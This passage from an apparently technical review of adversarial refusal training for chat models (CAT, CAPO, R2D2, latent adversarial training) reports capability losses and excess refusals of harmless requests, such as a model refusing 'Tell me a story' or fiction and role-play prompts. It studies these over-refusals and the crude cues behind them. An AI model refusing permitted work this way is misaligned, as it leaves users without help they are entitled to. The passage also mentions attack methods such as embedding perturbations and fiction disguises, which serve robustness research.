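| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

The losses after CAT range from 14 to 75 points. ER-CAT, Fu and Wang's variant, also penalises uneven singular values in the embedding matrix. It helped Vicuna and Mistral but hurt Llama-3.1. Fu and Wang also weighted the adversarial part of the loss at 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, so the lower weight may explain the improvements. Varying the strength of the singular-value penalty had no consistent effect.

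These figures combine refusals with worse answers and include any harm from the extra training itself. Xhonneux and colleagues ran a more useful comparison with a second method, CAPO. Its training set contains no ordinary requests; instead, the method penalises the model for drifting from its original predictions. They trained two models with and without the attacks, then tested them on general knowledge (MMLU) and school science (ARC).

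| Model and test | Before | Trained without attacks | Trained with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, MMLU | 38.9% | 38.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemma-2B, ARC-Easy | 71.4% | 80.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemma-2B, ARC-Challenge | 41.5% | 52.2% | 37.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini, MMLU | 69.4% | 65.3% | 67.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini, ARC-Easy | 71.1% | 69.0% | 71.6% |
| Phi-3-Mini, ARC-Challenge | 50.5% | 44.6% | 45.2% |

Adding attacks to the training lowered Gemma's score on the science questions by 12 to 15 points. Compared with the original model, the drop was only 3 to 4 points, because the same training without attacks raised Gemma's scores. Phi-3's scores fell because of the training itself, and adding attacks did not lower them further.

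Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made a similar comparison with Llama-3-8B. The model's MMLU score was 63.8% at the start, 63.9% after ordinary refusal training, and 61.3% after refusal training with attacks on both embeddings and later layers. It complied with all or nearly all harmless requests throughout. The loss of about 2.5 points is much smaller than most of the losses Fu and Wang found, though the two studies measured different abilities. MMLU is also a multiple-choice test, so it may not detect a decline in the quality of longer answers.

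### Refusing to tell a story

Some adversarially trained models refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this with 40 harmless requests, written as commands in the same style as the harmful requests used in training. The model trained with R2D2 answered 42.5% of them. Phi-3 answered 97.5% before adversarial training, 65% after CAT and 90% after CAPO. Gemma and Mistral still answered all of them after CAT.

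Standard benchmarks can miss this problem because they often leave out the formatting that marks a message as part of a chat. The R2D2 model scored 61.7% on MMLU without that formatting, but it refused to answer 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions when the formatting was included.

Attacks may not be the cause of such refusals. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave Llama-2 refusal training without attacks, its compliance with harmless requests fell from 97.6% to 93.6%. When they added attacks on embeddings and later layers, compliance was 96.2%. The standard errors are 3.5 and 1.6 points, so the two methods may not differ, but these results provide no evidence that the attacks made refusals more common.

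### A cruder cue or a lower threshold?

A model might refuse more harmless requests because it has become worse at recognising harm, which would resemble the switch to less predictive features. Or it might recognise harm as well as before but have a lower threshold for refusing.

CAT could lower the model's threshold for refusing without changing its features, because it attacks only the harmful requests. Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score, with an average of 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. If both kinds of error matter equally, the best threshold is 1. If an attacker can lower the score of every harmful request by 1, the best threshold drops to 0.5, and the model then refuses about twice as many harmless requests.

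Signal detection theory can separate the two explanations. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, define

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

where H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, F is the share of harmless ones, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal distribution. A higher d′ means that the model tells the two kinds apart better. A lower c means that it is more willing to refuse. In the example, a model with a lower threshold and one with a cruder predictor can refuse the same share of harmless requests:

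| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| Lower threshold | 93% | 31% | 2 |
| Cruder predictor | 69% | 31% | 1 |

Gupta and Tanwisuth used these measures on 13 chat models, varying the instructions in the system prompt. The instructions mostly changed c and had a smaller, less consistent effect on d′. Their study didn't include adversarial training, but taking the same measurements before and after such training would show which explanation is right. The test would need borderline requests, because d′ is hard to estimate when a rate is at 0% or 100%, and the original Llama-2 in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments already refused every direct harmful request.

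The pattern of refusals suggests that more than the threshold moved. A change in threshold alone should first make a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Linux process. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one when asked politely. Polite wording also got it to comply with harmful requests. The model had apparently learned to refuse commands, because the harmful requests in its training set were mostly commands. The attacks in its training only added text after the request, so they could never remove this cue.

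This is the closest parallel to the switch among these chat models, since the cue survives the attack but is a poor predictor of harm. The parallel is incomplete, because nobody showed that the model had previously used better but more fragile cues. A narrow training set might have taught the model the same shortcut without attacks.

*CHASE* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model trained against text attacks that another model found through reinforcement learning. The trained model refused too many harmless requests involving fiction, role-play and games, which are also common disguises for harmful requests. The paper calls this a heuristic learned from the attacks. Fiction may well predict harm among attacks, but it does so poorly among ordinary requests, so the excess refusals are partly a failure under distribution shift.

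Language models can also rely on crude cues without adversarial training. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) traces Llama-3.1-8B's unnecessary refusals to words such as "dangerous" and "explode", even when they appear in a request for a party cake recipe. So if an adversarially trained model relies on a crude cue, the adversarial training didn't necessarily cause it.

Researchers can also examine the model's activations. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) takes the average activations for harmful and harmless requests and uses the difference between them as a direction for harmfulness. Researchers can measure how well a request's position along this direction predicts harm, which shows what the model represents, and add or remove the direction to see whether it affects refusal. A direction may predict harm without affecting refusal, and *HARC* (2026) finds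 separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which differ most in late layers. If adversarial training only lowered the threshold for refusal, harmful and harmless requests should be as easy to separate by their activations as before.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, compared such activations in three versions of Llama-2-7B. After latent adversarial training, harmful and harmless requests seemed harder to separate in plots. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless activations, compared with about 54% in the original model and 49% after training with embedding attacks. This hints that the model used a cruder predictor after latent training but not after embedding training. The evidence is weak, because two-dimensional plots can hide differences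 that the model still uses, and Abbas and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless requests.

### When attacks on embeddings improve accuracy

Researchers used embedding attacks to make language models more accurate on ordinary text before they used them to protect chat models. FreeLB, first released in 2019, did this for models such as BERT, fine-tuned for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Xhonneux and colleagues list several later methods that also improved performance, including SMART and part of the training of DeBERTa.

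SMART is meant to make the model smoother, so that its output changes little when an embedding moves slightly, and FreeLB is meant to make the model's predictions invariant to such moves. This can help when labelled examples are scarce, as it did in Raghunathan and colleagues' flat staircase and in the image classifiers that Tsipras and colleagues trained on few examples.

Adversarial training may also do less harm to clean accuracy when it perturbs word embeddings instead of pixels. A small shift in an embedding leaves the original word identifiable, so the label stays correct and the altered sentence serves as an extra training example. In an image, a similarly small change can erase a faint pattern that predicts the label.

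This kind of smoothing could help GPT-2 much less. Elimadi's models trained on a billion tokens, far too many for a model of that size to memorise easily, so overfitting was probably a minor problem.
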